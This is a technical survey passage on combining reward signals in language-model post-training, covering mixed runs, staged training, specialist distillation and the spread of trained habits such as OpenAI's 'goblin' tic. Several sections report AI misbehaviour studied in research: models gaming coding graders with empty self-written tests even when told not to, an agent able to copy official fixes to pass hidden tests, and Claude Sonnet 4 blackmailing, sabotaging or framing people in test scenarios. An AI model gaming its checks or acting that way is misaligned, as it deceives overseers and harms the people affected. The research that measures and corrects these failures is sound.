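*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that NVIDIA trained on all its environments at once. An environment is a set of tasks with a way to score the answers, and NVIDIA's covered mathematics, programming, instruction following, search, chat, tool use and long documents. The company had trained its earlier models in separate stages for different tasks, which often made some abilities worse. It found simultaneous training more stable, less prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) and better overall. The paper's graphs show benchmark scores rising steadily during the mixed run, but they don't include a staged run for comparison.

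In a mixed run of this kind, an environment's share of the prompts determines its influence, as weights would in a weighted sum. Each prompt belongs to one environment, so its answers are compared only with one another, and GRPO's normalisation puts the advantages from every environment on the same scale. A pass-or-fail maths reward and a five-point chat score therefore affect the update about equally per prompt. An environment loses influence when many of its prompts get the same score for every answer, because those answers then have zero advantage. If maths and chat each supply 100 prompts to an update, but on 70 of the maths prompts the answers all pass or all fail, only 30 maths prompts contribute a reward signal, compared with 100 chat prompts.

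NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model, on human preferences in a separate RLHF stage between two runs of the mixed stage. In the RLHF stage, a generative reward model compared two answers at a time, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and scored each from 1 to 5. Comparing every pair among 16 answers would have taken 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, which took 16.

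The policy's reasoning grew longer during this stage, although the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA responded with a bonus for being shorter than the rest of the group. It also added another conditioned reward, an extra bonus for the shortest answer if its quality score was in roughly the top fifth. Together, the two bonuses made the output 30% less verbose with no loss of accuracy.

By June 2026, NVIDIA had found that adding many environments to a mixed run leaves each one with only a few samples per update, which dilutes its signal and makes the mix harder to balance (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Ultra's mixed run used 512 prompts per update for about fifteen areas, or about 34 each if split evenly. NVIDIA kept the mixed run, but then trained more than ten specialists and merged them into the main model.

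NVIDIA moved preference training into one of these specialists, the one for chat. Larger policies had become better at exploiting the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or less capable than they were, so NVIDIA built the new reward model from Ultra itself. The new model can also follow written principles, so when the developers found a weakness after one round of chat training, they could target it in the next without retraining the reward model.

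*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two pipelines. Super, with 120 billion parameters, went through reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, then RLHF, then a merge with specialists in video, visual tool use and alignment. Lightning, with 30 billion parameters, went through only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

Super's results are also a reason for caution about AI-judged chat scores. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, where an AI judge compares answers, Super won 52.7% of comparisons and the much larger Ultra won 34.3%. Human voters on Text Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, rated the two about equally, with style-adjusted ratings of 1420 ± 12 for Super and 1426 ± 7 for Ultra. Super's rating is preliminary, and the models differ in too many ways to attribute either result to the order of training.

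### One stage after another

*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 744-billion-parameter model released that February. After supervised fine-tuning, its developers trained it on reasoning, then on agent tasks such as fixing software and searching the web, and finally on general behaviour. The reasoning stage itself mixed mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in roughly equal proportions, and the developers saw steady gains in all four.

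The general stage has three aims. The first is basic correctness, which covers factual errors, faulty logic and ignored instructions. The developers treat it as a prerequisite, because a polished answer that contains errors can mislead the user. The others are emotional intelligence, meaning empathy and a natural manner, and quality on particular tasks such as translation or role-play. No single signal covers all of this, so they blend three:

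| Signal | Stated strength | Stated weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward models, which give a finished answer a score | Steady scores and efficient training | Easier to exploit through superficial patterns |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

Being easy to exploit is a worse weakness in a reward signal than giving variable scores, because random errors tend to average out and systematic ones don't. *GLM-5* reports neither the weights of the signals it blends nor a test with one of them removed, so the blend is supported only by argument.

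The developers also added answers by expert human writers. They had noticed that optimising only on model-generated answers tends to produce "model-like" text, which is often wordy and formulaic. Reinforcement learning alone would not easily fix this, because if every answer in a group is formulaic, the best of them still gets a positive advantage. Human-written answers add examples that the policy would rarely have produced itself.

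*GLM-5* confirms NVIDIA's complaint about training in stages. Training the model for one objective after another gradually weakened the skills it had learned in earlier stages. The covariance rule predicts this loss for any earlier skill that tends to accompany lower scores on a later reward.

Zhipu's remedy was a final stage of on-policy distillation, with copies of the model saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers. The current model answered prompts from those stages' training sets, and the teacher from the matching stage supplied the probability it would have given to each token in the answer. Training then moved the current model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The developers needed only one answer per prompt, because they compared the model with its teacher rather than comparing several answers with each other.

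### Separate specialists and a merge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the previous model and uses on-policy distillation instead. It trains specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each with its own fine-tuning, prompts and rewards, then distills more than ten of them into one student.

They also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty, so that one penalty didn't have to suit both quick replies and long proofs.

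DeepSeek also dropped scalar reward models, which output only a number. For tasks that no program can check, it wrote rubrics and had the policy apply them as a generative reward model. Reinforcement learning improved the policy's judging along with its answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. But a policy that grades its own answers may miss the same faults it makes when writing them, and rubrics can reward padding even when every verdict is correct. The paper reports no comparison with a separate judge.

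The student learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. The KL divergence is the same measure as in the KL penalty, except that it now gives the student's distance from a specialist instead of from its own starting point.

Suppose the student is partway through a maths answer and gives the next word a 60% chance of being "therefore" and a 40% chance of being "perhaps". The maths specialist would give them 90% and 10%. The divergence at this point is

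$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.31$$

A simpler version of the method uses only the word the student wrote. The advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's, so "therefore" gets +0.41 and "perhaps" gets −1.39. The average over the student's choices is −0.31, so on average this update also reduces the divergence, but any single update is noisy. *GLM-5* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* use this version. DeepSeek's developers say the noise often makes training unstable, so they compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

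Either way, the student gets much more detailed feedback than a reward provides, with 1,000 corrections for a 1,000-token answer instead of one score. The pressure also fades as the student approaches the specialist, whereas training against a reward model keeps pushing for higher scores. Distillation can therefore copy a specialist's over-optimisation, but it doesn't push the student to over-optimise further.

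### Why each prompt needs its own specialist

The benefit of merging depends on which specialists teach which prompts. Suppose every specialist taught on every prompt, with weights that add up to one. The student that minimises the loss would then be

$$\pi \propto \prod_i \pi_{E_i}^{\,w_i}$$

If each specialist is the idealised policy for its own reward $r_i$, and all of them trained from the same starting point at the same $\beta$, the exponential formula turns this into

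$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{\beta \sum_i w_i r_i}$$

Averaging specialists on the same prompt produces the same policy as training on a weighted sum, so it has all the same trade-offs.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA avoid this by matching prompts to specialists, so the student learns mathematics from the maths specialist and programming from the coding one. That works when the signals concern different tasks. It doesn't help when helpfulness and safety conflict on a medical question, because both signals apply to the same answer. Some specialist still has to learn from both signals, and its developers have to combine them by one of the methods already described.

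Merging can also fail because the specialists are too different. NVIDIA's teams developed the teachers and the student in parallel, often with different fine-tuning data, and their first merges gave poor results. They suspect the student wrote answers unlike anything the teachers had seen, which made the teachers' probabilities unreliable. To bring the student closer to the teachers before merging, they briefly fine-tuned it on data from each teacher's own training. They then merged in two rounds, starting some of the second round's specialists from the first round's merged model.

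### A direct comparison on small models

None of these laboratories has published a controlled comparison of the three arrangements at full scale. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares separate policies with combined rewards on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Its method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward, plus a single "negative" policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which policy is used.

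PRISM combines the policies as the model writes. At each token it computes

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \gamma z^-$$

where $z_k$ holds the scores that reward $k$'s policy gives to the possible next tokens, $z^-$ holds the negative policy's scores, and the weights satisfy $\sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$. Developers can change the weights after training. In exchange, every token takes several times the computation, because each policy has to score it.

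The table shows what percentage of answers were correct and what percentage were in the required format. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and BFCL tests tool calls.

| Model and test | Sum of rewards | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GPQA: correct | 29.5 | 28.4 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GPQA: format | 17.0 | 26.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPQA: correct | 27.9 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
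| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPQA: format | 77.5 | 76.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA: correct | 29.9 | 29.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA: format | 88.0 | 85.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BFCL: correct | 51.3 | 52.1 | 53.5 |

PRISM does best in every row, but mostly because of format, and its lead in correct answers is small. The paper's headline gain of 17.8 points, on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, averages correctness and format over two benchmarks. Its second-largest gain, 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, appears to contain an arithmetic error. The paper gives the model's GPQA average as 58.45, but the three figures behind it average 47.62, which reduces the gain to 2.6 points. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 33.9% of GPQA questions correctly before any of this training, and every method lowered that accuracy, though PRISM lowered it least.

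The most useful result comes from Liang and colleagues, who trained tool-calling models on correctness alone, then added a format reward, then a length reward. PRISM's correctness hardly changed, while GDPO's fell noticeably. The plain sum kept its correctness but did much worse on format and length. This supports the claim that rewards interfere with one another when they share an update. The experiment doesn't test distillation, because PRISM never compresses its policies into a single student.

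### What the student fails to learn

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, looked at what distillation leaves behind. They trained 8-billion-parameter maths specialists on three datasets, distilled them into students that started from the same model, and compared the results with mixed reinforcement learning on the same data. On problems like those in training, the students nearly matched their teachers. On harder competition problems, every version did worse than the model had done before any of this training:

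| Training | Change on harder problems, in points |
|---|---|
| Specialist trained on one dataset | −11.4 |
| Student distilled from one specialist | −8.6 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning on several datasets | −15.7 |
| Student distilled from several specialists | −11.2 |
| Student distilled from a stronger 32-billion-parameter model | −3.0 |

The results suggest that distillation is an incomplete solution but works better than the mixed run. The size of the losses needs some caution because the researchers classed a benchmark as unfamiliar if at least one specialist had dropped to 97% or less of the starting model's score, which builds some loss into the comparison. That choice doesn't explain why the distilled students lost less than the mixed runs.

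Students also had trouble combining skills learned from different teachers. In one experiment, the student improved at programming and at understanding long documents, but it scored 44% on questions about long programs, the same as before training. Its two teachers scored 50% and 58%. A model trained with mixed reinforcement learning scored 46% on those questions but got worse at long documents in general. On average across three such pairs of skills, distilled students scored 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks, and models from mixed runs scored 26% below.

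Broader training data helped. When the 32-billion-parameter teacher taught from a mixture with 10% more varied maths problems, the student beat its starting point on all five maths benchmarks. In another experiment, using the starting model as an extra teacher on coding prompts improved five of eight scores outside the trained area and lowered the score in the trained area by only 0.18 points. NVIDIA took a similar precaution with Ultra, using the model from the mixed run as its own teacher in areas that no specialist covered.

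Wang and colleagues didn't tune the proportions for either method, so a well-balanced mixed run might have done better. On a small arithmetic task they built, mixed reinforcement learning, after some initial fine-tuning, eventually overtook distillation. The distilled models stalled at 80–90% accuracy on held-out combinations of operations. A likely reason is that a distilled student learns only from its teachers' probabilities, while in reinforcement learning a checker can reward correct answers on problems the teachers get wrong.

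### What separation solves and what it leaves

Training specialists separately removes one important source of conflict. While the maths specialist is learning, no chat reward can push its weights in another direction, and its developers can choose a length penalty or training schedule for mathematics alone. Some conflict returns at the merge, when prompts from different specialists share a batch and update the same weights. Wang and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues (a different group from the one that published the over-optimisation curves) that found conflict and imbalance between capabilities in multi-teacher distillation, even on the training tasks.

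The proportions therefore still matter. DeepSeek weights each specialist by its relative importance, and Zhipu mixes its teachers' prompts in what it calls appropriate proportions, but neither gives a rule for choosing them. How a developer adds up the loss can also change the balance. NVIDIA's formula sums over the tokens in an answer, while Zhipu's averages over them. With equal numbers of prompts, a 20,000-token coding answer contributes 40 times as many terms to NVIDIA's sum as a 500-token chat answer, but the two count equally in Zhipu's.

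Training specialists separately also leaves each one's quirks in place. NVIDIA's software specialist was rewarded for passing hidden tests, which it could have done by finding the official fix in the project's later history. NVIDIA deleted that history from the training environment and blocked the agent from downloading it again. If it had missed this shortcut, merging the specialists through distillation would have taught the student to look for the fix too, because distillation rewards the student for matching the teacher and doesn't run the tests.

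Most specialists also learn from more than one signal. NVIDIA's specialist in instruction following and factuality combined checks on instructions, a reward for admitting uncertainty that the developers adjusted during training, and a human-preference reward to keep the answers from deteriorating. A specialist like this can have all the problems of a weighted sum, but they are easier to trace. If the merged model starts flattering users, its developers can test the chat specialist on the same prompts to see whether the flattery began there.

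For a developer with only a few environments, a mixed run is the simplest way to start, and NVIDIA still uses one without a merge for its smaller model. Separate specialists are worth the extra work when there are too many tasks to balance in each update, or when improving one task keeps damaging another. Successive stages are the hardest of the three to justify, because both NVIDIA and Zhipu found that later stages damaged earlier skills, and Zhipu needed distillation anyway.

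## When a reward changes behaviour outside the cases it was meant for

Separate training lets developers choose which prompts a reward scores, but the reward can still change the model's answers to other prompts. In the exponential formula, the policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, so a reward given only on maths questions would leave casual chat unchanged. A real model, however, uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one prompt can change its answers to others. The covariance rule doesn't predict these changes, because it covers only the prompts that the reward scores.

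### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI first noticed in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in answers asked the company to check for both words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

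The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they clustered in responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

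The prompt explains part of this, but OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for playing the Nerdy personality well. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as the words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

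OpenAI thinks that recycled text can spread such a habit further. If the reward favours playful answers and some of them mention goblins, those answers can end up among the fine-tuning examples for the next round. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further digging turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

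OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

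### Tracing a habit to a signal

Other developers can repeat OpenAI's investigation, with a few additions that would make its conclusions firmer.

The developer first finds where the habit clusters by counting it separately for each system prompt, product setting, type of task and model version, then dividing each group's share of the habit's occurrences by its share of responses. For the Nerdy personality the result is about 27, where 1 would mean no clustering. OpenAI points out that if the habit came from a general internet fashion for goblins, mentions of them would have been spread more evenly. Clustering is only a correlation, though. People who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games, and the prompt encourages playful language. Running the same requests through an older model, with and without the prompt, would show how much of the habit comes from the prompt and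 the users' topics.

The next step is to compare training outputs that show the habit with outputs for the same task that don't. Keeping the task the same matters because fantasy stories often include goblins and may score well for unrelated reasons. OpenAI used Codex to make these comparisons.

The developer then scores both groups with every signal in the mix and calculates the average gap for each dataset. OpenAI reported how often the gap was positive but not how large it was, and the size determines how much training changes behaviour. For a rare word, a gap of $\Delta$ in the combined score multiplies its rate by about $e^{\beta\Delta}$ in idealised training. A 175% rise requires $\beta\Delta$ of about 1, so at $\beta = 5$ a gap of 0.2 would be enough.

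A signal can also appear responsible by chance. A signal with no preference about goblins would show a positive gap in roughly half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. A signal with no preference would show a positive gap in at least 16 of 21 datasets 1.3% of the time. If a developer checked ten such signals, there would be about one chance in eight that at least one of them reached 16, so it is safer to confirm the result on new data.

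Even a reliable gap doesn't show that the reward responds to the word itself, since answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout. The developer can test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring the answer again. OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The training prediction is the same either way, but the repair is not. If the reward favours whimsy in general, another creature may replace the goblins once they are filtered out. The raccoons and pigeons suggest this could happen.

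OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tracking the habit's rate through training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. This involves saving copies of the model at intervals and giving each copy the same requests under both conditions. It comes closer to showing a cause than the scores do, because the habit grows while the reward is being applied. A habit picked up in pretraining would already be there at the start. But other signals and data in the same run could have caused some of the growth.

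Training again without the suspected signal would test whether it caused the change in behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of Anthropic's standard process when researchers suspect a particular training environment. Testing the goblin case would take four short runs from the same starting model, covering every combination of personality reward on or off and creature words kept in or removed from the fine-tuning data. If the words become more common outside the Nerdy prompt only when the reward is on, the reward is responsible. If they also become more common with the reward off and the recycled answers left in, the data can produce the habit without the reward. The frequency of rare words fluctuates, so each run would need a few repeats.

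OpenAI published no comparison of this kind for the goblins. Because it removed the reward and filtered the data together, a decline in later models won't be enough to tell which change mattered more. OpenAI's explanation is still very plausible, because four kinds of evidence point to the same reward.

### Why some habits stay with their prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions, partly because of the goblins. They fine-tuned two models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising the user, and exploiting coding tests. Each run used one of 15 system prompts, which made 120 trained models. For each model they calculated

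$$\text{narrowness} = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}$$

The researchers left out prompts that asked for the habit. If a habit is common under the training prompt, near-zero narrowness means it has spread to other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation centres on the default persona, the helpful-assistant manner that a model has when no system prompt changes it. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activations from that default. The farther a prompt moved them, the narrower the habits learned under it tended to stay, with average correlations of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. They use the distance to rank prompts, not to forecast how far a habit will spread.

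Habits trained under some prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", also appear under other prompts. After the larger model was trained to mention goblins under that prompt, it mentioned them in 60% of answers under the same prompt and 51% under the others. When it was trained under a "playful mentor" prompt instead, the difference between the two rates was 62 percentage points.

That seems to contradict OpenAI, whose Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, but the two used different measures. Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from the other, while OpenAI compared proportional increases. Suppose mentions rise from 2% to 8% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.025% to 0.1% without it. Both rates quadruple, so the habit has spread in OpenAI's sense. The gap between them also grows from about 2 points to about 8, so the habit is narrow by Zhao and colleagues' measure. Across hundreds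 of millions of conversations, users will notice the smaller rate too.

A model's earlier training also affects how far a new habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained some models on goblins first without a system prompt, then under other prompts. After the second stage, these models had an average narrowness of 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 for models that had skipped the first. The first stage also made sycophancy learned afterwards spread more widely, reducing its narrowness from 20.7 to 7.4. OpenAI's recycled answers could have had a similar effect if they entered the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether they did.

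To test the explanation more directly, the researchers added a KL penalty that applied only to answers written without a system prompt, which kept the default persona close to its original state. In the smaller model, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed at around 60%. The spread of the behaviour to other prompts therefore seems to depend heavily on changes to the default persona, at least in supervised fine-tuning.

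### Shortcuts that continued after a ban

Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train the 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a flawed reward. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself and accepted the answer if the function finished without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution. The system prompt during training described a programmer, except in one variant that asked the model to cheat. The researchers then counted how often the model gave a wrong solution with a self-written test that passed, including under a prompt that explicitly prohibited this.

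| Training | Cheating, programmer prompt | Cheating, prompt that forbids it | Correct, programmer prompt | Correct, prompt that forbids cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% | 39.3% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO with a prompt that asks for cheating | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% | 37.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the default persona | 0.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 44.9% |

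Standard GRPO taught the model to cheat about half the time, and the explicit ban made no difference. An ordinary KL penalty prevented the cheating but also most of the learning. The penalty on the default persona prevented the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy, even though it was never applied to the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this penalty discouraged the shortcut early enough that the policy rarely sampled it, so the reward rarely reinforced it. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the small differences in accuracy mean little, but the differences in cheating are far too large to be explained by variation of that size.

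The fourth row shows results for inoculation prompting, which means requesting the bad behaviour during training. The aim is for the model to associate the behaviour with the request and not show it without the request. The method worked poorly and inconsistently here.

This experiment shows one form of misbehaviour spreading to new instructions. It doesn't show that models that cheat on tests will also misbehave in other ways, and the evidence on that is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which shortcuts learned in a company's production training led to sabotage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested two models that had learned to exploit coding rewards, and neither gave any misaligned answers on the main test. But one of them, a version of GPT-4o, showed more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic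 persona", though less than models trained on bad advice, which did become broadly misaligned. The main test may therefore have missed a smaller change.

### Useful habits that spread

Developers can't write a reward for every situation, so they usually want training to carry over to new ones. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained the NVIDIA model separately on each of five datasets, so each effect can be traced to one dataset. The datasets came from Surge AI, the authors' company.

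One model was trained on single requests with many constraints. Its reward was the share of criteria met, plus a bonus for meeting all of them. The training raised its score on MultiChallenge, a test of conversations with several turns, from 58.3% to 66.6%, which was as large as the gain on the benchmark most like the training data. Before this training, the model often answered the latest message but missed something from an earlier one. A long single request also spreads its requirements over earlier text, so going back for them was useful in both settings.

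Another dataset consisted of questions about PDF documents. Training on it also raised the pass rate on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that need software tools, from 13.5% to 21.5%. The model had learned to look things up before acting, and the share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 71.5% to 56.8%.

However, this model also broke task rules more often, in 40.0% of cases, up from 34.7%. A model trained directly on tool use broke them less often, in 32.5% of cases, down from 37.3%. The tool-use reward dropped to zero or below when the model changed something it should have left alone, while the document reward had no such penalty. Searching for information therefore carried over to the new tasks, but following their rules had to be trained. A model that gets further into a task may also have more chances to break a rule.

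The model trained to read charts with software tools gained 11.2 points on Surge AI's chart benchmark with the tools, but only 0.2 points without them. The constraints training made the model more careful about formatting, and it added unrequested bold text less often. However, the model also put indented lines inside code blocks more often. The markers around these blocks weren't indented, which broke the required pattern, and the share of answers that met an indentation constraint fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

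### Safety training that stayed narrow

Anthropic has found it harder to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". For example, Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time.

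The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of situations very similar to the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. Training on answers in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1%. But training on situations so close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. The researchers call this risky because it removes the behaviour that would have warned them of the problem, while most of the problem remains.

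A quite different dataset, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked better. Three million tokens of it matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model trained on it also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning was essential. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

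Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that the original misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in the training, not from a reward that encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a task to carry out. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat examples in reinforcement learning, test scores improved faster, even though the tools were never useful.

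Training aimed at one failure can also change behaviour in cases it didn't target. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. The agents had optimised for several safety benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that worked on only one.

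### Reconciling the results

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards. People say a quirk has spread if it turns up even occasionally where it shouldn't, but they say a safety fix has carried over only if the bad behaviour becomes rare everywhere. The same amount of transfer can therefore meet the first standard and fail the second.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) increased 24 traits, such as sycophancy and risk-taking, one at a time in three models, using four methods that included GRPO. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

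Suppose, purely as an illustration, that behaviour in other situations also moves a quarter as far as in the situation that training targets. If training shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by 4 in the target situation, it shifts them by 1 elsewhere:

| Behaviour | Before training | In the target situation | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verbal habit that training encourages | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.27% |
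| A serious failure that training discourages | 22% | 0.5% | 9.4% |

Outside the target situation, the verbal habit is now 2.7 times as common, and users may start to complain about it. The rate of the serious failure has more than halved there, but it still happens in almost one case in ten, so an auditor would call the fix narrow.

Different standards can't explain everything, because training on near-copies of Anthropic's test barely helped even on that test. It also matters what the training examples share with the new situation. Looking up a fact before using it helps with both PDFs and office software. Refusing a harmful request in a chat gives a model little practice in resisting a harmful shortcut during its own task, while reasoning about someone else's dilemma gives it more. A verbal habit such as using metaphors can spread between situations that share almost nothing, because nearly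 every answer has room for a metaphor.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what a model was trained on beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning developed different values because their documents differed. A result from one company's model may therefore not hold for another's, even with the same reward.

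Developers can't yet predict such effects well from a description of the training. Hunter and colleagues found, for instance, that fine-tuning models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to help with harmful requests. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning, its forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.35. The side effects of GRPO correlated at 0.42 with those of fine-tuning on the same traits. The best predictor of GRPO's effects on one model was its effects on other models, with a correlation of 0.63. A trial with the same reward and algorithm on a smaller model is therefore likely to be more informative than a quick fine-tuning test, though they ran each combination only once and kept the training short.

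Their results also support including a run without the suspected signal. Some traits moved in the same direction almost regardless of what the researchers trained, and fine-tuning on neutral examples moved them too. One model drifted back towards its pretrained version, becoming less caring towards users and more willing to help with harmful requests. A developer who saw these changes after adding a reward could easily blame the reward, when any further training might have caused them.

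## Testing a new mix of signals and correcting it

Some tests of a new signal need no training and take an afternoon, while others need several training runs or weeks of people using the model. Running the quick tests first makes sense because they can rule out a bad signal early, but a signal that passes them can still go wrong in training.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

The team first checks what the signal responds to by taking answers from the current policy, changing one feature of each, such as length or agreement with the user, and scoring both versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models this way, while Fein and colleagues instead added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt.

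A small sample can show a preference that isn't real. With 100 pairs, a measured preference of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true rate might be 50%, which is no preference. With 400 pairs, the margin is about 5 points.

The size of a signal's preference matters more than how often the signal shows it. Suppose one signal prefers the longer answer in 90% of pairs, by an average of 0.01, and another prefers it in only 60% of pairs, by an average of 0.3. At $\beta = 5$, if every pair had the average gap, the first signal would multiply the odds of a long answer by 1.05 and the second by 4.5. The team should also measure the gap in the combined score, where other signals may cancel it or add to it.

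Pairs that test agreement have to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Suppose a signal scores agreement 0.5 higher than disagreement when the user is wrong and 0.3 higher when the user is right. A flat penalty of 0.6 on agreement would make the signal favor disagreement in both cases, even though the user is right in the second. Pairs that test confidence likewise have to include both right and wrong answers, each in a blunt and a hedged version.

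Edited pairs cover only the features somebody thought to list, and they don't measure how often the policy would produce those features. An edit also often changes more than it should. Shortening an answer, for example, usually removes content too. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on fixed answers can't settle whether a correction worked. This applies to edited pairs as well, so the next step is to train a policy.

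### Training with and without the signal

The basic test compares two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with the new signal and one without it. The model without it has to be trained too, because further training changes some behaviours whatever the reward. Extra runs with the new signal at two or three other weights show whether a side effect grows steadily or appears all at once. Meta's test of heart reactions followed this plan and held the weights of the other signals constant.

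Holding the other weights constant doesn't fully isolate the effect of the new signal under GRPO. Suppose the main signal has a standard deviation of 0.4 within a group, and the new signal, after weighting, has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is uncorrelated with the main one. The total reward then has a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO divides by this total, so the main signal's contribution to each advantage falls to 80% of what it was. A quality might therefore decline because the new signal penalises it, or only because the main signal now counts for less.

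An extra run can help show whether quality declined because the new signal diluted the others or because it is biased. In that run, the team shuffles the new signal's scores among the answers to each prompt, which keeps their spread but removes their information. If quality declines just as much with shuffled scores, dilution is probably the cause, and the team can check the weights before looking for a bias in the signal.

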